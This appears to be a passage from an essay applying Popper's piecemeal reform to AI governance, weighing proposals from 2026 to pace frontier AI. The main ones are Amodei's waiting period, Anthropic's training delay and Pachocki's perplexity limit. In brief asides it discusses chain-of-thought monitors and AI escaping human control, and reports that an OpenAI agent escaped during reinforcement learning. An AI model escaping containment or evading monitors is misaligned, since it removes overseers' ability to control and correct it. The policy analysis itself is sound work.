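Ten policies that a government can adopt or reject have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to try. If the policies form five pairs and interact only within each pair, the government needs to test only four combinations per pair, or 20 in all. The economist Herbert Simon, whose work on complexity Alexander cites, thought that most complex systems divide roughly in this way. He imagined a building whose rooms are split into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly among the cubicles in a room and slowly between rooms, so an engineer can study one room at a time over short periods. Rapid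 AI change might make some parts of society affect each other faster, for example if employers stopped hiring graduates of a course within months instead of years. Governments would then need to plan school and employment policies together, but probably not road maintenance.

If almost everything did interact, a single design would be harder to get right. Suppose the two welfare policies together score 9 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Adopting both is better on average than staying at 5 if p is more than 50 per cent. If the government can reverse a failed package and end up at 4, p only needs to be more than 20 per cent. So reformers can reasonably make quite bold changes when they can reverse them.

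Now suppose that planners have an 80 per cent chance of designing each part correctly, and that one wrong part spoils the whole. A package of two parts then works 64 per cent of the time, and a package of ten works 11 per cent of the time. Even if the ten-part design were just as easy to reverse, it would have to score more than 13 to be worth trying, and more than 38 if nobody could reverse it. Close links between problems are a reason to change several things together, but they also make a large design more likely to fail.

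How well a combination of reforms works may also change during the transition. Alexander notes that fitness depends on the environment, and that the dodo did well on Mauritius until Dutch sailors arrived. If a new AI model made the old one's refusals harder to detect, the combination that scored 9 might score 4 by the time officials had trained for it. Planning a package that takes two years to introduce requires predicting conditions two years ahead, and planning one for the whole of society requires predicting much further ahead.

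### Large commitments that people corrected in parts

Alexander's historical examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s and the reforms of Clement Attlee's British government after the Second World War. Both governments had a vision of the society they wanted but did not plan every detail. He thinks the preceding crises made people willing to accept changes they would otherwise have resisted, and he stresses that voters supported both programmes.

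The British reforms were planned as a package. In his 1942 report on social insurance, William Beveridge wrote that his scheme would work only alongside family allowances, a national health service and high employment. Sickness benefit, for instance, would cost too much if sick people could not get treatment. The health service and the new insurance system both began on 5 July 1948. The health service soon cost much more than ministers had expected, and in 1951 the government introduced charges for dentures and spectacles without having to redesign the insurance system.

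Roosevelt signed two laws on 16 June 1933. One let industries write codes that fixed wages and prices, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. The other created insurance for bank deposits, which Americans still have. The country could therefore discard one part of the New Deal and keep another. However, neither programme had to keep up with a technology that was changing every few months, and the government had years to adjust both.

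Some policies do not work at all on a small scale. Schulman's *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975) criticised political scientists for assuming that governments can always hand out benefits bit by bit. It identified a class of indivisible policies, with crewed space flight as the main case. His later book, *Large-Scale Policy Making*, argued that many policies fail because governments commit too little money and organisation to meet the objective, though it also discussed the special risks of large schemes. A network to detect new pathogens might also be indivisible, since one that covered a single airport would miss most infected travellers.

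Yet even an indivisible goal can be approached in tested steps. Before it landed anyone on the Moon in 1969, NASA had practised orbiting, docking and flying round the Moon on separate missions. To save time, it did skip the traditional stage-by-stage testing of large rockets, and first flew its Saturn V in November 1967 with all three stages live. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Engineers traced the faults using data from the rocket's instruments and ground tests, and the third flight carried three astronauts to the Moon and back.

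NASA could learn from several simultaneous failures because it had put instruments throughout the rocket and understood the physics. Governments have much cruder measurements of society and a weaker theory of how it works. The Moon programme also left the rest of American society largely alone, so it is poor evidence for planning a whole society.

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed "mixed scanning", a way to combine large decisions with small ones. He compared it to using weather satellites with two cameras, a wide-angle one to cover the whole sky in little detail and another to examine areas that looked important in the first camera's images. Officials would review the whole field roughly, make a few fundamental decisions, and then proceed in small steps within them.

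Etzioni (1999), in *Mixed-Scanning Revisited*, gives the Truman Doctrine as an example of mixed scanning. After the United States decided to contain the Soviet Union following the Second World War, it made many small decisions about Greece, Turkey and Iran that make sense only in light of that larger decision. He also admits that his proposal had led to steady discussion but very little empirical research. Mixed scanning is therefore a sensible description of how to divide attention, but there is no good evidence that governments that work this way do better.

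Rapid change would make the wide-angle review more useful, because harm might appear in a place that officials had no reason to examine. Fundamental decisions would also go out of date sooner. A government that repeats the review every year can revise those decisions, but Etzioni's own example shows how hard revision can be, since containment guided American policy for about four decades.

### Which decisions have to come early

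Irreversible decisions are a problem for trial and error, but comprehensive planners cannot learn from an irreversible mistake either. A comprehensive plan may also include many irreversible steps that a more modest government would never take. The natural response is to identify the few steps that nobody could undo and make special rules for them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, uses the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could affect the value of the whole future, such as new weapons, seizures of power, and the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious. It considers the objection that there is no need to prepare for these challenges now, because superintelligent AI can solve them if developers make it safe, and nothing else will matter if they fail.

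They answer that some problems will arrive before such AI can help, and that some opportunities will close. The table gives examples of what they would start early and what they would mostly leave until later.

| Matter | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI | Now | Almost everyone can agree while nobody knows who would gain the power |
| Sharing the benefits of superintelligence between countries | Now | A country that has already won has little reason to share |
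| Claims to resources in space | Now | Countries may make major agreements around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years |
| What an AI system should do if a president's order seems to break the constitution | Now | Rules for today's systems could carry over to far more capable ones |
| Civil servants' use of advanced AI | Now | Changing purchasing rules and training staff take time |
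| Nanotechnology and technology that reshapes people's preferences | Mostly later | These will probably come late, though a few people should become experts |
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Mostly later | AI may soon do far more of this work than people can |

The case for agreeing to share power before anyone knows who will win depends on how people value power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country with a 20 per cent chance of ending up with everything would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, because the first fifth of a vast amount of power and wealth is worth more to it than each later fifth. Once the country has won, it is choosing between 20 per cent and 100 per cent, so it no longer has a reason to agree. They accept that a promise to share is hard to make credible.

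MacAskill and Moorhouse propose separate reforms and do not describe a finished society. A parliament could let civil servants use better AI without deciding who owns asteroids, and a treaty on asteroids would not require a particular kind of economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want some rules to be temporary or conditional. For example, a limit on claims in space might start only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. And they propose agreeing on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers, so that people don't argue over each small advance.

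The reforms do affect one another. Merging the leading AI projects could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it could also concentrate too much power. Giving AI systems legal rights might reduce their incentive to seize power, but it might also rule out some methods of making them safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore warn against pursuing any issue in isolation. Their approach resembles Alexander's multifaceted engineering, in which reformers work on linked problems at the same time without redesigning the whole of society.

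They also warn against rigid worldviews and expect to change their minds, perhaps dramatically, but some of their proposals work only if people cannot change them. For example, a promise to share power is useless if the winner can cancel it. Popper accepted a few commitments of this kind, since a democracy that let its voters abolish elections would have no way to correct that mistake. The danger is in making too many of them. A permanent rule against seizing power protects later reform, but a permanent division of the solar system might only preserve what negotiators guessed in 2027.

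### The long reflection as a plan

Whether the long reflection is a comprehensive plan depends on which version its supporters defend. In *The Precipice*, Ord hopes that humanity would eventually reach a verdict on its best future that would hold for all time. A Popperian would doubt that any verdict deserves to be treated as final. But Ord thinks ordinary life and progress would go on during this debate, and that humanity needs to be confident about the broad shape of its aims before each step that could lock in much of the future.

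In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that it would be worth spending centuries on a long reflection before locking in a set of values or settling other star systems. He says this is unlikely to happen and treats it as an ideal to approach. As a more practical aim, he proposes a "morally exploratory world", in which many cultures and political systems coexist, people can speak and move freely, and societies try out different institutions, for example in cities with their own laws. This is much closer to Popper's piecemeal reform than to a comprehensive plan, because people would learn by comparing the results of different ways of living.

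MacAskill acknowledges what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people may have to make some rules permanent, such as a ban on conquering everyone else, to keep the future open. This resembles Popper's paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates even those who would destroy tolerance may lose it.

Such rules would be easier to enforce for some irreversible steps than for others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an agreement, at least a temporary one, that nobody send probes beyond the solar system without wide international consent. The agreement would give people time to work out how to govern space, and would leave life on Earth almost unchanged. Other countries could probably see a large launch that broke it.

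Now suppose anyone with a laptop could take an irreversible step, such as releasing a self-copying program that nobody could remove. To prevent that for a century, an authority would have to watch every computer in the world. The rule would be as short as the one about probes, but enforcing it would require something like the control over society that Popper feared. So a long reflection becomes less like a modest reform and more like a comprehensive plan as dangerous steps become more numerous, cheaper and easier to hide.

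### Planning also takes time

Advocates of a single design sometimes overlook how long it takes to make one. Alexander gives the example of London's Elizabeth line, a 42-kilometre railway that was first proposed in 1919, won Parliament's approval in 2008 and opened in 2022. He admits that Britain may be unusually slow, since builders finished the Empire State Building in little more than a year. But even a fast government would need to find out what people wanted, reconcile their objections and train staff for every institution, when it already lacked the time to do this for one.

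Reformers can instead save time by working on unconnected problems at once. Ten reforms that take 18 months each would take 15 years if done one after another. If the reforms form five linked pairs, and five teams each introduce both reforms in one pair at the same time, all ten could be in place after 18 months. This would strain parliaments and civil services, and if every reform applied everywhere at once, it would be hard to tell which reform caused which effect. Starting the pairs in different regions would make the effects easier to separate. The five teams would not need to agree on what an ideal society would look like.

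A planner who can ignore objections could move faster, but may also silence the people who would warn it to stop. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government reorganised most of rural China into large communes within a few months. Officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain from villages based on these false figures. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign. Mao dismissed him and intensified it, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

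Wartime Britain shows that a government can sometimes plan widely while leaving people free to criticize it, but Britain had an agreed aim. People facing an imminent pandemic or attack might also agree on an aim, which would justify sweeping measures against the danger. Their agreement would not settle what kind of schools or courts they ought to have afterwards, and AI could transform both without bringing people to agree on an aim.

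### A framework of rules or direction by officials

A government that neither designs society as a whole nor leaves everything alone still has to choose how to intervene. In chapter 17 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper distinguished two methods. The state can make a legal framework of protective institutions, such as rules that limit what a landowner may do, or it can authorise officials to act as they think necessary to achieve the government's aims.

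For example, a law might require every employer that uses AI to reject applicants to give reasons and let a person review the decision. Employers would then know their obligations, rejected applicants would know their rights, and researchers could study whether the reviews work. If a ministry instead decided month by month which firms may use which system, outsiders might not know why one firm got permission and another did not.

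Popper thought that people could apply trial and error only to the legal framework, because its rules are public and stay in place long enough for people to see their effects. He expected discretionary decisions to make life unpredictable. He also expected them to multiply, because each one creates a need for further adjustments. He still accepted them where a framework would not work, and his main example was the government's annual budget.

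The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek drew a similar line in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), comparing it to the difference between putting up signposts and ordering people to take a particular road. He was more suspicious of state intervention than Popper, but he accepted limits on working hours and bans on poisonous substances as long as they applied to everyone.

Rapid change creates a difficulty for both of them. Popper wrote that the framework can be "slowly changed", but a framework that changes slowly might regulate AI systems that nobody uses any more. Ministers would then be tempted to give officials wide discretion, often for good reasons. For example, a regulator that found a dangerous flaw in a hiring system should not have to wait for a new statute before acting.

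Legislators can reduce the need for discretion by writing rules about results. For example, a law that made firms liable for wrongful rejections would still apply when the technique changed, so it would last longer than a law that named a particular technique. Legislators can also write the procedure for change into the law, as governments did in the Montreal Protocol with its scientific reviews and two-thirds votes. When officials need emergency powers, the law could make each order expire after six months and require them to publish their reasons. Officials could then decide quickly and still produce evidence that others could use.

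This approach works less well for the most advanced models. Only five or six companies build them, so a general rule for developers is close to an order addressed to those companies. Officials who check whether each system is safe will have to make judgements that no rule can fully specify. Even so, a legislature can decide what the officials must examine, how soon they must explain their decisions and who may appeal.

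### When planners' knowledge goes out of date

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, planners could eventually work out the right arrangement and keep it. As it is, much of the useful knowledge is about particular places and moments, and the people who have it cannot easily pass it on to a central office. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise, though hardly any know whether a mine has closed or a new industry has started buying it.

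By this reasoning, faster change makes central planning harder. If 10 per cent of the facts in a plan go out of date each year, 59 per cent are still correct after five years. If facts went out of date ten times as fast, only 35 per cent would still be correct after one year, and about half of one per cent after five.

Planners could also use AI to gather facts faster. If they revised the plan every six months, they would be back at 59 per cent. Alexander suggests that AI connected to many sensors might do much better than Soviet planners did, at least in normal conditions. But he expects unpredictable events to limit the improvement to modest gains in resilience, well short of solving the problem of planning a society.

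Planners with AI would still face two other difficulties. First, everyone else would have AI too. Firms would use it to invent products and change suppliers faster, so planners would have to predict a more complicated economy than the Soviet one. Second, a comprehensive plan is harder to revise than a database because its parts depend on one another. If planners close a training college because they expect AI to do the work, revising the forecast does not bring back the teachers. If planners revised everything twice a year, people would also have nothing stable to plan their own lives around.

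Gladish, an independent scholar, takes the point about knowledge further, arguing that Popper's own account of how knowledge grows supports market freedom over the piecemeal interventions Popper favored. Markets do run many experiments at once, and firms that misjudge their customers soon find out. However, prices reflect little of the harm to people outside the sale. Nobody who bought a refrigerator in 1970 paid more because it damaged the ozone layer. If AI brings more such harms, governments will need to correct them more often, even as their detailed plans become less reliable.

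A plan requires more knowledge of the future than a rule does. A legislature can require companies to report accidents without knowing what the accidents will be, but a ministry that assigns every worker a new occupation has to know which jobs will exist in ten years.

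## Whether open-society principles favour slowing AI

A legislature that writes durable rules still needs time to find out whether they work. If AI changes society too quickly for that, one remedy is pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. Popper wanted people to be able to correct their mistakes, but he also distrusted officials with the power to decide what others may do. People who share his values therefore disagree about pacing.

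### The case for more time

The case for slowing AI starts from how long societies take to correct their mistakes. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. In the cycle model, even a society that used AI to shorten its correction cycle to about 20 months had time for only one attempt when the harm doubled every four months. If the harm doubled every twelve months, it would have time for five. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would rise from 33 to 87 per cent.

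Slowing AI development, however, would do most to delay harms that require a better model than anyone has yet, such as a cyberattack that today's systems can nearly carry out. Even if every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, firms could keep replacing entry-level workers with existing models, and fraudsters could keep cloning voices. Governments would still have to regulate how people use those models.

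The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a stronger reason for caution in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage fires, car accidents and epidemics through trial and error. Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because nobody could learn from the first mistake. People would have to foresee the disaster and act before it happened.

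Popper liked to say that science lets our theories die in our place. In an existential catastrophe, people would die along with their theories, so a follower of Popper can accept Bostrom's argument about such catastrophes and still use trial and error for everything else. But the argument supports slowing AI only if some AI failure would be this bad and might come without a smaller one first. It also does not settle what governments may do about the danger. Bostrom thought that, as a last resort, a powerful country might have to infringe other countries' sovereignty by acting without their consent.

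### What enforcement might need

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and he thought humanity might have avoided one only by luck. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and among billions of people a few would do it. For civilisation to survive, governments would have to stop nearly all of these people in advance, which Bostrom thought would take "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He did not claim that such an invention exists, and he acknowledged that a despot could abuse the surveillance.

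Popper's test of a democracy was whether people could remove their rulers peacefully, which would be very hard to organise if officials were always listening.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects to this way of thinking in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which favours "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, over "stasis", a world engineered for stability and control. Toner finds a preference for stasis in several ideas popular among people who worry about AI safety. They often assume that fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be safer. They want to keep dangerous technology in few hands, and in 2023 many of them wanted governments to license the training of advanced models. Toner also criticises the habit of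 asking for a "theory of victory" because it fixes attention on a single end state, which is much the same complaint Popper made about blueprints.

Postrel proposed five requirements for the rules of an open-ended society:

1. They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge.
2. They apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways.
3. They allow commitments that people can understand, trust and enforce over a long time.
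4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They provide a framework within which people can set up competing, more specific rules.

Requiring a licence for every training run fits these standards poorly, since a developer with a new idea would first have to persuade a board. A law that makes developers publish their safety tests fits them well, because outsiders can criticise the results and competing auditors can develop better ways to check them. Toner favours transparency, protection for whistleblowers and outside audits. She also values models that anyone can download, though she would make the most advanced ones somewhat harder to release.

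She does not think freedom for developers is enough. In her view, a world in which AI systems make the decisions and people are dead or powerless would not be dynamic, even if its economy were full of invention. But she thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway if black balls are real, and that many dangers are grey ones whose severity depends on how society handles them. Her point about grey dangers is more persuasive, because governments that treated them as black would take on the drawbacks of surveillance without needing it. Her pessimism about true black balls seems too quick, since a delay might give people time to find a defence.

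One reply to Toner is that Postrel's rules need a fairly predictable world. Two companies cannot make a lasting commitment if a new technology makes the terms meaningless within months, and people cannot build specific rules inside a general framework without time to try them. This argument is similar to Alvin Toffler's warning in *Future Shock* (1970) that people and institutions become disoriented when change comes too fast. Another part of the reply is that the freedom of AI developers is distinct from the freedom of everyone else.

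Limits on half a dozen AI companies might leave millions of schools, firms and councils freer to experiment, because a trial they began in September would still be relevant the following summer. This is the best defence of slowing AI on open-society grounds. A speed limit on a residential street has a similar effect, since it restricts drivers but lets other people cross the road and children play outside.

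The analogy holds only while the limit restricts few people. Only a handful of companies can now train the most advanced models, because training takes enormous computing power. Inspectors could check their data centres and records without looking at anyone else's computer. But Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a model costs $1 billion to train today, training an equally capable one would cost about $4 million in five years and $17,000 in ten. A government that wanted to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would then have to inspect thousands of firms, and later hobbyists.

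A temporary limit needs only modest enforcement, while a permanent one would eventually need something close to the surveillance system Bostrom described. Slowing AI fits an open society best when it gives people a few years to build defences, such as more secure software and better detection of new diseases. If they did not use that time, they would face the same danger later, with many more people to monitor.

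### People who would wait for the benefits

Popper thought relieving suffering was the most urgent task of public policy. He also rejected the idea that one generation may sacrifice itself for a later one, and wrote that the living have a claim not to suffer where it can be helped. Delaying AI might postpone medicines that would relieve a great deal of suffering.

Slowing AI could delay benefits that would save many lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will eventually prevent one death in ten, and that slowing AI for six weeks delays this benefit by six weeks. About 700,000 people would then die who would otherwise have lived.

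The real loss would probably be smaller. A new drug takes years to get through trials and approval, so if regulators already have more candidates than they can handle, a delay in the laboratory might make little difference to when patients get it. Hospitals could also keep using existing models while developers waited to train the next one. But if the next model could design a much better drug, some patients would die because of a delay they had no say in.

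A catastrophe would also kill people who are alive today. On the same figures, a six-week delay would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by one in 10,000. But nobody can measure so small a change, so someone could use this calculation to defend a delay of six weeks or of sixty years. It would be more useful to require that each delay be used for specific work, such as better protection against theft of a model, and that people be able to check whether the work was done.

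### Forecasts and historical prophecy

Arguments for slowing AI rely on forecasts that it will keep improving quickly. Popper condemned writers who claimed to foretell the course of history, so critics might say that extrapolating from past AI progress is the same mistake.

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper distinguished laws from trends. A trend such as population growth may last for centuries and then stop within a decade because the conditions behind it have changed. He thought historicists went wrong by treating trends as unconditional. The forecast that AI will improve rapidly as long as companies keep adding chips and finding better algorithms is conditional, and people can test it. The claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 whatever anyone does is a prophecy, and so is the claim that nobody can slow AI.

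Popper also contrasted two kinds of prediction. A weather forecaster may predict a typhoon, which people cannot prevent but can shelter from. An engineer predicts that a shelter will stand only if people build it in a certain way. Popper wanted social science to make more predictions of the second kind. For AI, that would mean predicting what happens if a company runs a model with certain abilities and its monitors cannot follow what the model is doing. A rule based on measured abilities needs much less foresight than one based on the expected date of an intelligence explosion.

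Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends rules of this kind. Under an "if-then commitment", a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if its model can do some dangerous thing. Mature industries such as nuclear power assess risk in great detail, but the knowledge needed to do this for AI could take decades to build up. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to publish rough rules early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. He suggests critics should worry less about whether early rules are rigorous and more about how often companies revise them and whether the companies settle open questions.

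This is close to Popper's method, in that the rule is treated as an experiment. But a company that revises its own rules can also loosen them when they become inconvenient.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even conditional forecasts justify drastic measures, because they think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably enough to base policy on it. They argue that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because society would then depend on a few systems and fewer people would learn to defend themselves. They prefer policies that build resilience, such as incident reporting and stronger defences outside the AI companies. For example, a bank that confirms large payments by calling the customer back is protected against cloned voices however good the cloning gets.

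Resilience is useful even if the forecasts are wrong. It may not be enough against very fast harms, because in the cycle model a society gained little time by tolerating more harm. Defences that slow the spread of a harm help more, but they take time to build. Someone who prefers resilience might therefore still accept a short delay in releasing a dangerous model so that hospitals and banks can prepare.

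### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

To count as piecemeal reform, a proposal to slow AI should be limited, have measurable results, come up for review, and be open to criticism by the people it binds.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI research may soon become automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. In an early count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff.

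The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. This is an argument from option value. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some of them had doubts even about this. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new institutions would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

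Their open disagreement is what Popper would have hoped for, and the request is modest. But it is hard to say what would count as success. A government could fund meetings for years without finding any way to verify that a company in another country had slowed down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter from the other side, arguing that it understated the danger and that "security measures" would be futile against systems that could rapidly improve themselves.

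### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz lists the five principles that he wants in any American law on advanced AI:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit them;
- outside evaluators must work inside the companies with access like that of employees;
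- a speed limit must prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement;
- the law must pace the frontier.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, pacing the frontier would mean blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety improvements. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he expects great benefits from advanced AI and wants to keep authoritarian states from building it first.

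He compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. People would study the new model during the wait, which a qualified agency could extend. This would make little difference at present, because a major new model takes months to develop anyway. But if AI became able to build its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year instead of perhaps fifty.

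The rule restricts developers very little unless the acceleration happens, so legislators could adopt it without first agreeing on a forecast. They could also count the days easily and repeal the rule if it proved useless.

But the rule limits only how often a company can use a stronger model to build the next one, not how large each improvement may be. Frequency and size both matter, as Lindblom pointed out about reforms. Capability thresholds would have to limit the size, and Amodei's proposal depends on who sets them and how. An agency that could extend the wait without limit could also turn a short delay into an indefinite ban, so the law would need to set a maximum length, require published reasons and provide a right of appeal.

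Inspectors would also have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the rule, which exempts safety work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how much computing power the company devoted to each kind of research. METR estimated that research there had doubled in speed, but the true increase might have been anything from 30 per cent to threefold. If evaluators with unusual access could not see how the company divided its computing power, outsiders could not tell whether it was limiting the exemption to safety work. Amodei's embedded evaluators might solve this problem, but only if companies could not withhold such records.

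### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how far the model behaves as people intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

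A six-week delay is small and easy to end, and it is meant to allow time for specific work. But the public cannot learn much from it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that nobody outside will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its own work is good enough. The company had already told investors, in its share-sale filing of 26 October, about a delay of more than a month. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in the filing could have legal consequences.

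Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November, before the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the essay, though several things may have contributed. If investors did treat the delay as good news, companies can take small precautions without much commercial harm. The rise also gives companies a reason to announce precautions they would have taken anyway.

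Anthropic could make the delay a better experiment by publishing what it wanted to improve, how it would measure the improvement, and what result would make it wait longer. If it then resumed in January, outsiders could at least compare its decision with the standard it had set.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and not cross it until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He suggested measuring the models' progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

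To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers record p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p).

A lower L means better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own computer code. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37 and 40 per cent respectively. A later model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further major abilities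 at about 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50 per cent. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, and that Pachocki does not know which abilities would appear and is not proposing it as the limit.

A single published number would let a legislature or a group of companies set a rule in advance and see when a developer came close to it. Pachocki admits several weaknesses, including that companies test their models on different texts, so 0.76 at OpenAI does not mean the same as 0.76 at Google. A neutral body could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret collection of texts.

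Methods that improve a model without improving its predictions would be harder to deal with. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity, and more reinforcement learning may do the same. A limit on perplexity alone might push companies to rely more on these methods. One of OpenAI's agents escaped during reinforcement learning in September, so the limit could encourage a kind of training that developers have already had trouble containing. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help if those measurements covered the finished system.

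The standard for continuing is also missing. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Without a milestone, a temporary limit could become permanent because nobody could show that it should be raised. More probably, it would fail when the company nearest the limit declared its monitors good enough.

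On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much more intelligent than people. They proposed limits that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and wanted developers to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman thinks society will soon have to choose how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

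Limits that move as people learn fit well with Popper, and they resemble the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo modelled. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no particular role. The plan also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. If society is to decide, people outside the companies need some way to vote, sue or appeal. Amodei's plan provides more of this because it would be a law.

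The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Limited | Measurable | Reviewable | Open to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Yes, it concerns only tools for later use | No test of success | No date for review | Signatories published their doubts |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | Yes, if extensions have a maximum | Days are easy to count, but the type of research is not | Legislators could repeal it | Companies could object in public, and would need a right of appeal |
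| Amodei's capability thresholds | Depends on where they are set | Depends on tests that keep up with the models | Legislators could revise them | Outsiders would need the test results |
| Anthropic's delay | Yes, at least six weeks | Only by Anthropic | Only by Anthropic | Outsiders lack the evidence |
| Pachocki's common limit | Yes, if there is a milestone for raising it | Within a company, but not yet between companies | No one has defined the milestone | Companies would have to agree, but the public has no set role |
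| Altman and Brockman's rising limits | No starting level | The same problems as perplexity | Limits would rise with safety and human ability | No set role for governments |

The waiting period comes closest to a piecemeal reform. It would require access to a few companies but no surveillance of the public, and it would restrict almost no one until developers were close to the danger it was meant to prevent.

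### Rivals who do not slow down

Each company has a reason to keep going if its competitors do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that companies can withstand a slowdown of a few weeks. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law binding all American developers would remove this problem within the United States, but not abroad.

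This objection is serious on open-society grounds, because if a dictatorship gained a decisive lead in AI, democracies might lose the freedom that they had slowed down to protect. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept up their present pace.

An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that they might not. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, and have stayed that close partly by learning from them. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and can copy methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. It cites an estimate that the largest American laboratories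 have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

If American companies waited another six months to release each model, Chinese developers would also have to wait another six months to learn from it, so the gap between them might stay much the same. According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, so the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

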